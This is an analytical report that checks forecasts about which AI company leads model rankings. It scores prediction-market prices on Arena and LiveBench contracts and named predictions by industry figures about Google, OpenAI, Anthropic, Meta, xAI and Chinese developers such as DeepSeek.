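| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 Max | Anthropic |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | No listed model | Uncertain |
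| Oct 2026 | Google | No listed model | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Up to August 2026, the company that won the Polymarket contract was also first on the ECI at only four of the 13 month-ends. OpenAI led the ECI at the other nine and never won a Polymarket contract. The contracts are therefore a forecast of Arena's ranking and a poor guide to who leads on other measures. On 24 March, when OpenAI was first on the ECI, PredictMarketCap wrote that it had "just a 14% chance of having the best model by year-end".

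The mismatch was just as large in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had recently set a record on the ECI and was first on the Artificial Analysis index, but it entered IT之家's Arena list in seventh place, 24 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. With a gap of that size, voters would prefer Carbon about 53% of the time. On 24 November, Polymarket's traders put Google at 97.25% to win the month and Anthropic at 1.45%. The traders were nearly certain about the order of the ranking, even though voters see little difference between the models.

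#### Prices before settlement

The next table gives the favourite and its price at different times before six of these settlements, with Brier scores in brackets. The times in the middle columns are approximate. The 91% for December 2025 is from about six weeks before settlement, and the 70% for October 2026 is from 18 days before.

| End of | Winner | 6 months before | 3 months before | 2–6 weeks before | About a week before |
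|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | Google | – | – | Google 91% (0.01) | – |
| Jan 2026 | Google | – | – | – | Google 97% (0.00) |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | – | Google 74% (0.55) | – | Anthropic 97% (0.00) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | – | – | – | Anthropic 99% (0.00) |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Google 65% (0.42) | Anthropic 57% (0.19) | Anthropic 76% (0.06) | – |
| Oct 2026 | Google | – | – | Google 70% (0.09) | – |

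The January price comes from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists these contracts. The 99% for May and the 76% for June, both from about 26 May, are in Struct's *Will Z.ai have the best AI model at the end of March*.

The average score is 0.39 for the three forecasts made at least three months ahead, 0.05 for those made two to six weeks ahead, and close to zero for those made in the last week.

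The last-week prices are accurate, but that accuracy required little skill. The winning company changed in two of the 14 month-to-month transitions, or about 3% of the time per week. Someone who looked up the leader and knew that rate would also have given it a 97% chance of winning. PredictMarketCap similarly attributes the remaining 3% in March to the risk that a rival might release a model before the check. It adds that pushing a price from 97% to 99.9% would tie up a lot of money for a very small gain.

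That problem is worse over longer periods. A trader who buys at 95 cents six months before a market closes can earn at most about 5% over that time. Traders therefore have little reason to correct long-range prices near 0% or 100%, so those prices may overstate outsiders' chances. This effect does not explain why traders rated Google too highly in December.

October's contract is the best evidence in the traders' favour. On 13 October they gave Google a 70% chance, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). Google won. Anthropic had won the previous eight months, so anyone who picked the last winner would have been wrong. The traders' forecast would be less impressive if a Google model was already first on Arena that day, and 吳 does not say whether one was.

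In all the other entries in the table, the favourite was the company that had won the latest monthly settlement. Traders mostly predicted that the latest winner would win again, and gave it a lower probability for later dates. In Polymarket's results, that prediction was right 12 times out of 14 at one month, eight out of 12 at three months, and two out of nine at six months. Lowering the probability for later dates was sensible, but traders didn't lower it enough in the forecasts they made in December.

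These results are not enough to measure calibration, because only three models account for the first 11 of the 15 settlements. One release in February decided five months of contracts, so a forecaster who guessed that release correctly would have looked accurate from February through June.

### A disagreement over coding

Kalshi also has a contract on which company's model will lead LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. The contract is a useful comparison because it depends on test scores instead of votes, and because a panel gave probabilities for the same question.

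In late August, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported that Kalshi traders were offering almost 60 cents for Anthropic. A panel of eight gave Anthropic a median probability of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. The article calls it an AI panel made up of experts, so it is unclear whether its members were people or AI models.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first at the time with 85.99 points, about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had four of the top six models, and seven of the eight panellists thought the main open question was whether OpenAI would release a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, its brand for coding models. The traders' 60% was close to how often the leading company on the ECI was still first three to six months later, so the panel in effect judged this lead to be more fragile than most.

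The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi had not listed would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. This was a realistic concern, since a model from the unlisted company Abacus.AI was in fifth place.

If Anthropic wins, its price will score 0.16 and the panel 0.42. If it loses, the price will score 0.36 and the panel 0.12. One result will favour whichever was on the right side, but it would take many similar disagreements pointing the same way to establish which is the better forecaster. Both companies have released new flagship models since August, so the ranking behind the two forecasts is already out of date.

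The same article describes the risk that a leading model becomes unavailable, which benchmark scores cannot measure. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch on 9 June, and the model did not return until 1 July. Customers therefore could not use the model that led the ECI on 30 June. Anthropic still won June's Polymarket contract because of its older model, Opus 4.6.

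### The odds for 31 December 2026

Prices on which company will lead Arena at the end of 2026 have changed a great deal over the year. The table combines Kalshi's contract on model families with Polymarket's on companies.

| Date (2026) | Exchange | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Kalshi | 51% | – | – | 24% |
| About 7 February | Kalshi | 48% | – | 14% | – |
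| 24 March | Kalshi | 26% | 48% | 14% | 11% |
| About 3 April | Kalshi | 29% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| About 13 May | Kalshi | 18.5% | 59% | 17.8% | – |
| Mid-June | Polymarket | 13% | 66% | 11% | 4% |
| 29 July | Polymarket | 12% | – | 9% | 3% |

The January prices come from Solflare, the February and April prices from Octagon AI, and the March prices from PredictMarketCap. The May prices come from Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, the June prices from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, and the July prices from Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*.

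Polymarket's summer prices deserve little weight because so little trading was behind them. In mid-June, only 89 traders had taken part, according to Struct, and Orrery's *Will Google have the best AI model at the end of December* shows that Google's price of 14 cents was based on $288 of trading. At the end of July, some placeholder entries such as "Company B" were priced at 50 cents although nobody had traded them.

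Better forecasters may be able to beat these prices. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that builders of AI forecasting systems claimed to be beating Kalshi and Polymarket, and called the claims believable. Those claims are about prediction markets in general, though. On this question, Octagon AI's model gave Google 47.1% in February, when Kalshi's price was 48%, so following the model would have made almost no difference.

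Traders did better on the broader question of whether a company would reach first place at any time before the end of the year. In mid-May, traders on Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* gave Google a 77% chance, while Kalshi's price for Google being first on 31 December was 18.5%. Google was first by the end of October. But broader questions aren't always easier. In late January, Solflare showed xAI at 65% and OpenAI at 54% to have a top-ranked model during 2026, and neither had won a monthly contract by the end of October.

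In late November, there was no usable price for 31 December. DeFi Rate reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led Kalshi's December contract but gave no figures, and Polymarket had not yet opened its monthly contract for December. On 24 November, Google's models held the top three places on Arena, with 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points, so Google would keep the lead even if those models swapped places.

The settlements can serve as a rough substitute for a price. A company that won one month also won the next 86% of the time, which suggests that Google has about an 85% chance of winning December if it won November too. If Google does win December, January's price of 51% will have been the most accurate in the table, and traders will have moved away from the right answer over the next five months.

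## How did named predictions about Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI fare?

Of twelve dated predictions by people in or close to the industry, five were wrong, two were right, and two could be judged either way depending on how they are read. The other three were still open in late November 2026. In three of the five wrong predictions, a chief executive expected the company's next model to be the best in the world.

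| Made in | By | Prediction | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | Luke Sernau, Google | Open-source AI will overtake Google and OpenAI, to Meta's benefit | Wrong |
| May–Jul 2023 | Dylan Patel, Afzal Ahmad, Demis Hassabis | Sernau's conclusions are mistaken | Right |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Makers of the best 2025–26 models will be too far ahead to catch | Open |
| Jun 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Competing with OpenAI on foundation models is hopeless | Right about tiny teams, wrong about well-funded rivals |
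| Jul 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Llama models will be the most advanced from 2025 | Wrong |
| Sep 2025 | Elon Musk, xAI | Anthropic cannot win | Wrong |
| Late 2025 | Musk | Grok 5 will arrive in early 2026 and beat every frontier model | Wrong |
| Jul 2026 | Musk | Anthropic will soon have a successor to its best models | Right |
| Jul 2026 | Musk | Grok will soon beat rivals' largest models | Right on one index, wrong on others |
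| Aug 2026 | Musk | Grok 4.7 will exceed all current models | Wrong |
| Sep 2026 | Musk | Grok 4.9 may match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable | Open |
| Nov 2026 | Musk | Grok 5 will pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | Open |

The list is not a fair sample, so its share of failures is a poor guide to AI forecasting in general. Each prediction has a named author, a date and a checkable claim about one of the five companies. Such predictions tend to reach the news when a famous person makes them or when they fail, while careful forecasts that come true get little attention. Seven of the twelve are Musk's, since he often posts forecasts on X and reporters write them up.

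### The Google memo

Fortune (2023) reported that the Google engineer Luke Sernau circulated a memo inside the company in early April 2023. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis published the memo on 4 May in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). Sernau thought Google and OpenAI would both lose to open source, meaning the outside programmers who were adapting Meta's LLaMA model after its weights leaked in March.

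Sernau's argument rested on cost and speed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets people customize a model by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original weights alone, which cut the price of an improvement to about $100 and the time to less than a day. Improvements also stack, so one person can add better instruction-following and the next can add tool use. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses these additions. Sernau therefore expected small models, improved by many cheap updates, to overtake a few expensive large models.

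Part of his evidence came from Koala, a small model from Berkeley. When users compared its answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time.

That evidence was weaker than it looked. Ties counted in Koala's favour, and short chats hide differences on hard tasks. The test also used a version of ChatGPT that ran on an older model than GPT-4, which had come out in March. Some of the small models were trained on ChatGPT's answers, a practice called distillation. Vicuna, another of Sernau's examples, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Distillation is an inexpensive way to get close to a stronger model's performance, but it helps much less with surpassing it.

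In Epoch AI's July 2026 table, Meta's next release, Llama 2 (July 2023), scored 113 on the ECI, while GPT-4 scored 126. Meta did not pass GPT-4 until July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. No open-weight model had led the index by November 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity.

Sernau wrote that open models would "eventually" eclipse OpenAI. Because he gave no deadline, the forecast can never strictly be proven wrong. But he was measuring progress in weeks, and more than three and a half years have passed.

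He was right that OpenAI had no lasting protection from competitors, but the companies that caught up, Anthropic and Google, both keep their best models closed.

Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a note that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected its conclusions in an interview that summer. These critics have been right so far, although Hassabis had an obvious interest in the matter. Sernau was wrong even though he was arguing against his own employer's strategy, so having no commercial interest in a prediction does not necessarily make a forecaster more accurate.

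Pessimism about Google looked justified for almost two years. Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December 2023, scored nine points below GPT-4, and Google did not lead the ECI until March 2025.

Doubts about Google returned in August 2026, when Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described its position as shakier because its chief scientist and other top researchers had left and its flagship Gemini model had suffered setbacks. Ten weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon was close to the top of the ECI, and Google later won the October contract on Arena's ranking. Model rankings cannot confirm or refute Axios' suggestion, which was only that the trouble might let Meta or Musk's company replace Google as Wall Street's favourite AI stock.

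### Claims that nobody could catch up

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited India in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice president for the region, asked him how an Indian team could build foundation models, the large general models that underlie chatbots. According to DailyAI, Altman replied, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but added that it was the team's job to try anyway.

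The remark is much narrower when read with the full question. According to Analytics Drift, Anandan had asked about three very good engineers with $10 million each. Zee News printed the question without the engineers or the money, which makes the answer seem to be about a whole country rather than a tiny team.

Altman's prediction about tiny teams has held at the frontier. Anthropic, the first company to pass OpenAI on the ECI, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. But if he meant that competing was "hopeless" for everyone, the prediction failed in less than nine months, when Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed GPT-4. In February 2025, Altman told an audience in India that people may have taken the remark out of context, and that he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, Storyboard18 reported. Pre-training is the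 first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text.

Anthropic made a similar claim to investors in 2023, saying that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The claim is about models from roughly 2027 onwards, so it is still unresolved. It will be hard to score even then, because readers disagree about whether "anyone" includes OpenAI or means only newcomers.

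If the pitch meant that one company would pull away from all the others, the evidence so far suggests it was wrong. OpenAI was first at the end of 2025 in Epoch's later tables, and Anthropic passed it in June 2026.

The claim does better if it meant that a small group would pull away from everyone else. Every leader on the ECI since March 2023 has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. However, Axios reported in August 2026 that xAI's Grok 4.6 had scored essentially even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just behind Claude Fable 5. That result suggests other companies could still join the group in 2026.

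OpenAI and Anthropic both stood to benefit if people believed their predictions. Altman's remark could discourage competitors, and Anthropic's pitch gave investors a reason to invest soon. Both companies also treated money as the main barrier to competing with them. That reasoning applies to a team with a few million dollars, but not to rivals who can raise billions.

### Meta before and after Llama 4

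Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its model for free, and Meta could build their improvements into its products. This prediction was partly right. The Llama models gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, according to Fortune (2026), but rivals made more money by selling access to closed models.

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

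Zuckerberg published this on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and the timing helps explain the mistake. That model scored 128.99 on the ECI, one point behind the leader, the month-old Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year earlier, Llama 2 had been more than 12 points behind. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected Meta's next big model to take the lead.

Llama 4 came next, in April 2025. Its Maverick version scored 133.04, almost 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed Maverick's score the previous September, so Llama 4 was nearly seven months behind at release. The leading models were now reasoning models, and Llama 4 was not one. Zuckerberg's forecast depended on the frontier continuing to advance through non-reasoning models. By the end of 2025, Meta trailed the leader by more than 21 points.

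Extrapolating from Llama 4 would have erred in the other direction, by underestimating Meta. In early April 2026, Meta's best model with a score was still Llama 4 Maverick, which was almost 19 months behind the frontier. On 8 April, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.57. OpenAI had reached that level in December 2025, so the release cut Meta's lag to about four months. That estimate is rough because the 90% interval on Muse Spark's score is 11 points wide.

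Axios refers to "early obituaries" for Meta and xAI but doesn't name anyone who wrote one, so those predictions can't be scored. Meta's recovery followed an overhaul in which it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In August 2026 Meta released more models that competed mainly on price. One of them, Muse Glimmer, has open weights and is small enough to run on a laptop, much as Sernau had imagined.

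The people Axios interviewed that month were cautious. A Meta employee felt the company was still behind, and the fund manager John Belton said of Meta and xAI, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." Belton was describing the present, but his judgement would also have been a good forecast for the next three months on the ECI.

### Musk on Anthropic

In September 2025 Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", which, taken literally, is a probability of zero. Anthropic had not led the ECI for a year, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was three points behind GPT-5. Five months later Anthropic was first on Arena, and in June 2026 it was first on the ECI.

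Musk retracted his forecast in July 2026, writing "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He could have argued that the race was not over, because "winning" is vague. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

In the same post he called Anthropic the current leader and predicted that it would soon have "Mythos 2" ready. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5. It didn't release a model called Mythos 2, but it had released Claude Fable 5.1 by the autumn, and Fable 5.2 set a new ECI record in November. The forecast was right in substance, but it was easy to make because leading companies usually release another strong model within a few months.

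Musk's interests had changed between the two statements. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic was paying about $1.25 billion a month to use computers owned by SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026. He was therefore praising a customer as well as a competitor. Still, the rankings supported him, as three Anthropic models were at the top of the Artificial Analysis list that week.

### Musk's forecasts for Grok

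Musk's earliest forecast for Grok 5 on the list dates from late 2025, when he delayed the model to early 2026 and promised that it would "outperform every frontier model out there". Winsome Marketing's blog post *Elon Musk Delays Grok 5 to 2026, Claims It Might Achieve AGI* also reports that he gave the model a 10% chance of reaching human-level intelligence, the only numerical probability given with any of the twelve predictions.

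Grok 5 was not released in early 2026 and was still unreleased in November. xAI's strongest model from early 2026, Grok 4.20, scored 154.25 on the ECI in February, 1.6 points behind the leader. Musk had based his prediction on scale and infrastructure, including a model with roughly twice as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

On 8 July 2026 the company released Grok 4.5, which Musk called "Opus-class", meaning comparable to Opus, which had until recently been Anthropic's top line of models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company did not claim that Grok 4.5 beat its rivals' largest models, but Musk expected to pass them soon.

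On one measure he was right within six weeks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) shows the two models tied at 59 points on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, which tests long tasks that require tools, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Grok 4.6 was still behind Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' general index, and no Grok model led the ECI that summer. "Soon" and "beat" are vague enough that the prediction could be judged either right or wrong.

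In mid-August Musk made a bolder forecast, that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models" because of extra training on a large store of SpaceX data. Traders on Polymarket had just given xAI a 3% chance of leading Arena at the end of the year.

On 14 September, Musk wrote that Grok 4.7 was roughly as capable as Claude Opus 5.0, not 5.1, and still needed fixes to its handling of images and other media. *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the exchange. Opus 5 was already out in August, so Grok 4.7 had matched one of that month's models but not exceeded them all. Grok's rapid improvement from 4.5 to 4.6 probably made the forecast look safer than it was.

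In the same exchange he moved the promise to later versions. He said Grok 4.8 would be clearly better, Grok 4.9 might equal GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything. Asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to artificial general intelligence, he replied that Grok 5 would be the one. A forecast that a model "might" do something can't be proved wrong without a stated probability, so the result for Grok 4.9 would reveal little unless the model succeeded.

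These forecasts all compare a future Grok with models that rivals already have. Even if one came true, xAI would not be in the lead, because its rivals release new models in the meantime.

The promises about xAI's models look much better as forecasts of a lag. When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, OpenAI's o1 had passed its level two months earlier. Grok 4 matched o3 after 12 weeks, and Grok 4.20 was a little over two months behind GPT-5.2 Pro. Someone who ignored the promises and expected each model to match the best rival from two or three months before would have been close all three times. However, a follower's lag is smallest on release day, and xAI's grew after each launch until the next one.

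### The open forecast for Grok 5

On 10 November 2026 Musk conceded that the unreleased Grok 4.8 would be worse than Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Three months from that date is 10 February 2027.

This is the easiest of his Grok forecasts to check, because he named both a rival and a period. He didn't name a measure, and Grok 4.6 showed how much that can matter. The ECI would be a reasonable choice, since Opus 5.5 tied for first place on it in October, though a model released in early February might not have a score by the deadline.

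xAI's record on capability makes the forecast plausible. Opus 5.5 was out by 23 October, so passing it on 10 February would mean a lag of at least three and a half months, longer than Grok 3, Grok 4 or Grok 4.20 needed. The record on dates is much worse. About a year ago Musk expected Grok 5 within months, and he was still expecting it within months in November. A forecaster could think Grok 5 will probably beat Opus 5.5 when it comes out and still doubt that it will come out in time.

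The day after Musk's post, Epoch AI reported a record for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about five to seven months of progress ahead of Opus 5.5. Grok 5 could therefore pass Opus 5.5 on schedule and still be well behind Anthropic's best model.

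## How did predictions about DeepSeek and China fare?

Some forecasters wrongly expected Chinese AI developers to stay years behind American ones, and others wrongly expected them to take the lead soon. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

| Made in | By | Prediction | Result by late November 2026 |
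|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kai-Fu Lee, investor | China will overtake the United States within a decade | Open until 2028 |
| 2021 | US National Security Commission on AI | China could overtake within a decade if trends do not change | Open until 2031, and hard to score |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | The United States is two to three years ahead | Wrong |
| Nov 2024 | Schmidt | The United States is falling behind | Wrong |
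| Early 2025 | Prediction-market traders | More than a 40% chance that a Chinese model takes first place | Had not happened by December 2025 |
| Mar 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee | DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance will dominate in China | Wrong about the best models, open about the market |
| Nov 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China will win the AI race | No deadline |
| Jan 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | China may be only months behind | Right |
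| By Jul 2026 | Unnamed analysts | No Chinese model will match Claude Fable 5 until early 2027 | Open |
| Jul 2026 | Axios | China has erased America's lead | Right on one coding ranking, wrong on general indexes |
| Jul 2026 | Srinivas Padmanabhuni, AiEnsured | Open models will soon have no gap to close | No deadline, and the gap remained |

Some of these predictions are estimates of the gap at the time, which imply a forecast. If the United States is two years ahead, China should need about two years to match today's best American model.

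### Two ten-year warnings

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now invests in Chinese start-ups, published *AI Superpowers* in September 2018. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summarized the book's thesis as China overtaking the United States "within a decade". Lee was less definite in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an IEEE Spectrum interview about the book. Asked why China would "soon match or even overtake" the United States, he listed China's advantages but gave no date.

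He gave a much shorter period for business AI. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reports that he told an audience in New York that China could pass the United States in that area in as few as two years. Because he said only that China could do this, nothing that happened in those two years could have proved him wrong. A country can also lead in business uses without having the most capable model.

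He argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. The main algorithms were widely known, so success would depend on hard work, speed, capital and data. Chinese companies had an edge in data because a single app, WeChat, recorded how people chatted, shopped, paid and travelled.

That argument was half right. DeepSeek had a strong reasoning model just over four months after OpenAI released the first ones, the kind of rapid implementation he described. But discovery also mattered, because those first reasoning models gave OpenAI an unusually large lead on the ECI. Shopping and payment records mattered less than he expected, since chatbots learn mostly from text.

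The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on the technology, issued its final report in 2021. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* gave a conditional warning that China had the might, talent and ambition to become the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work were more cautious, writing only that they took seriously China's ambition to lead within a decade. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center also said China was on course to overtake the United States in the next decade unless the US mobilized.

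Trends did change, as Washington restricted sales of the best AI chips to China and American companies began spending far more on AI. The commission had asked for a stronger American effort, so its members can say the warning worked if China is still behind in 2031, and only a Chinese lead would clearly settle whether the warning was right.

### Eric Schmidt's changing estimates

As chairman of that commission, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told Congress that the United States was only one to two years ahead of China, according to USNI News' *U.S. Holds Slim Edge over China in Artificial Intelligence*. In a later interview on his website, given after his first trip to China in three years, he put the lead at two to three years.

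He repeated that figure at a conference in May 2024 and called such a lead "an eternity", according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. The same year, in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he told Gardels the lead was about two years and explained his reasoning. He said Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could do the same work with more of the slower ones, so the restrictions acted as a "cost tax" that delayed them without stopping them. He added that nearly all the work he had seen in China started from Western open-source models.

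Schmidt's estimate proved wrong within a year. GPT-4o took the lead on the ECI that May with a score of 128.8, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 eight months later. Even the lower end of Schmidt's range was about three times too long.

By then Schmidt had changed his mind. In CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, a transcript of a Bloomberg interview, he says he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, and adds, "I'm now wrong." He had been persuaded by Alibaba's Qwen and a model that the transcript spells "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan, which he thought had caught up or were very close. He went further at a Harvard forum on 18 November 2024, where The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported him as saying that the United States was falling behind and that China seemed to have found enough chips "to pull it off".

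That was an error in the other direction, since no Chinese model led the ECI then or in the two years that followed. The size of the revision was also a reason to doubt the estimates. Chinese developers would have had to make three years of progress in six months to go from two and a half years behind in May to level in November. It is much more likely that the first estimate overstated the gap and the second understated it.

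About a year later, Schmidt changed his view again and told another Harvard audience that China might fall behind because its companies had trouble raising money, according to Chang in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. Each time, his view of who was ahead followed the latest evidence he had seen, such as a visit or a new model, and he overestimated how long that evidence would hold.

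### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. On the ECI it scored between OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and o1, from December, so DeepSeek was at most about four months behind. The company reported spending only $5.6 million on computing to train its model, a figure that several researchers doubted.

Kubinec reports that traders' odds of a Chinese model taking first place passed 40% after DeepSeek released R1, then fell to about 2% by December 2025. Even at the peak, traders thought a Chinese lead less likely than not. Part of the later fall was probably because less time remained for a Chinese model to take first place. If none did so in time, the 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a coin flip.

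Demis Hassabis was less impressed by DeepSeek. In February, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that it was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" and that it seemed to have distilled some Western models. He had a commercial reason to play down a cheap rival, but if he was right about distillation, that would help explain why R1 came close to the best American models without passing them.

That spring, Kai-Fu Lee told Reuters that he used to think China was six to nine months behind "in everything", but that it was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some specific areas (reported in The Standard). In May, the security firm Recorded Future (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind, based on public ratings from user votes. Both estimates fit R1's position on the ECI reasonably well.

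### Why DeepSeek did not stay ahead in China

In March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee also predicted that the surviving Chinese developers would be DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (The Edge Malaysia, *AI pioneer sees handful of models surviving US, China shakeout*). He thought DeepSeek had the most momentum (TechNode, 2025). His list left out Moonshot AI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. He was not simply promoting his own business, since he also left out his company, 01.AI, which had stopped training giant models in January.

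DeepSeek lost first place in China within weeks. The scores below are from the table Epoch AI published with its analysis of the gap between the two countries.

| Released | Developer | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.33 |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 139.35 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 141.75 |
| 25 Jul 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.26 |
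| 24 Sep 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 145.28 |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.05 |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.60 |

Alibaba led by 0.02 points in April and 3.5 points in July. The April lead is too small to be meaningful by itself. By December, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within 0.7 points of each other, and the uncertainty in each score was several times larger than that gap.

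The order of China's leading AI developers kept changing in 2026. Early in the year, Alibaba and Moonshot launched new flagship models within hours of each other, according to eWeek's *China's 'AI Tigers' Pounce*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open-weight models with the frontier, and NDTV gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as examples. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) judged that no Western open model was as capable as K3 or GLM-5.2. Kai-Fu Lee's list had left out the developers of both models, Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba soon responded with a preview of Qwen3.8 Max, which it ranked second only to Claude Fable 5.

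He was predicting who would dominate the Chinese market, so he may still be right commercially. The American half of his forecast has been more accurate. He named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and every leader in Epoch's September 2026 scores came from one of the first three. On the older scores in the table above, xAI's Grok 4 passed OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, so xAI may briefly have led too.

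DeepSeek's best score rose by more than five points during 2025, but its rivals improved faster. If three developers are equally likely to have the best Chinese model next year, a forecast that names one of them has a two-in-three chance of being wrong. A forecast of how good the best model will be can still be accurate, because a disappointing release from one company matters little if another has a good one. DeepSeek's openness probably also sped up turnover in the lead, because anyone, including Alibaba and Moonshot, could download R1 and study it.

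Someone could be right about China and wrong about DeepSeek because R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company would have a model close to the frontier a year later, but weak evidence about which company it would be.

### Huang's race and Hassabis's months

On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." Later that day he issued a softer statement saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported both, along with his remark the week before that the United States was "well ahead today".

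Nobody can score the original prediction because it has no date and because Huang had called the competition an "infinite race" in April, which by definition nobody wins. The "nanoseconds" claim can be checked against Epoch's table, where the best Chinese model that day was Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had passed that model's score in April, almost seven months earlier.

Huang may have been talking about winning users and market share rather than having the best model. His statement went on to stress "winning developers worldwide", and a week earlier he had talked about the United States winning 80% of the global AI market. He also had reasons to sound alarmed, since he was complaining about proposed US state regulations and the US government was blocking sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, a market he valued at $50 billion. According to *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh,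 2025), he argued that the ban risked pushing China to catch up in chips.

Ten weeks later, Hassabis was more specific, saying on a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were "maybe" only "a matter of months behind". He said they were closer than people had expected a year or two earlier, according to *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026).

His estimate of "a matter of months" was right. On Epoch's scores for models released up to December 2025, the gap in mid-January was about nine months. The estimate would also have been right if the gap had been three months or eleven, so it took less skill than Kai-Fu Lee's figure, but it was still better than what Huang or Schmidt had offered.

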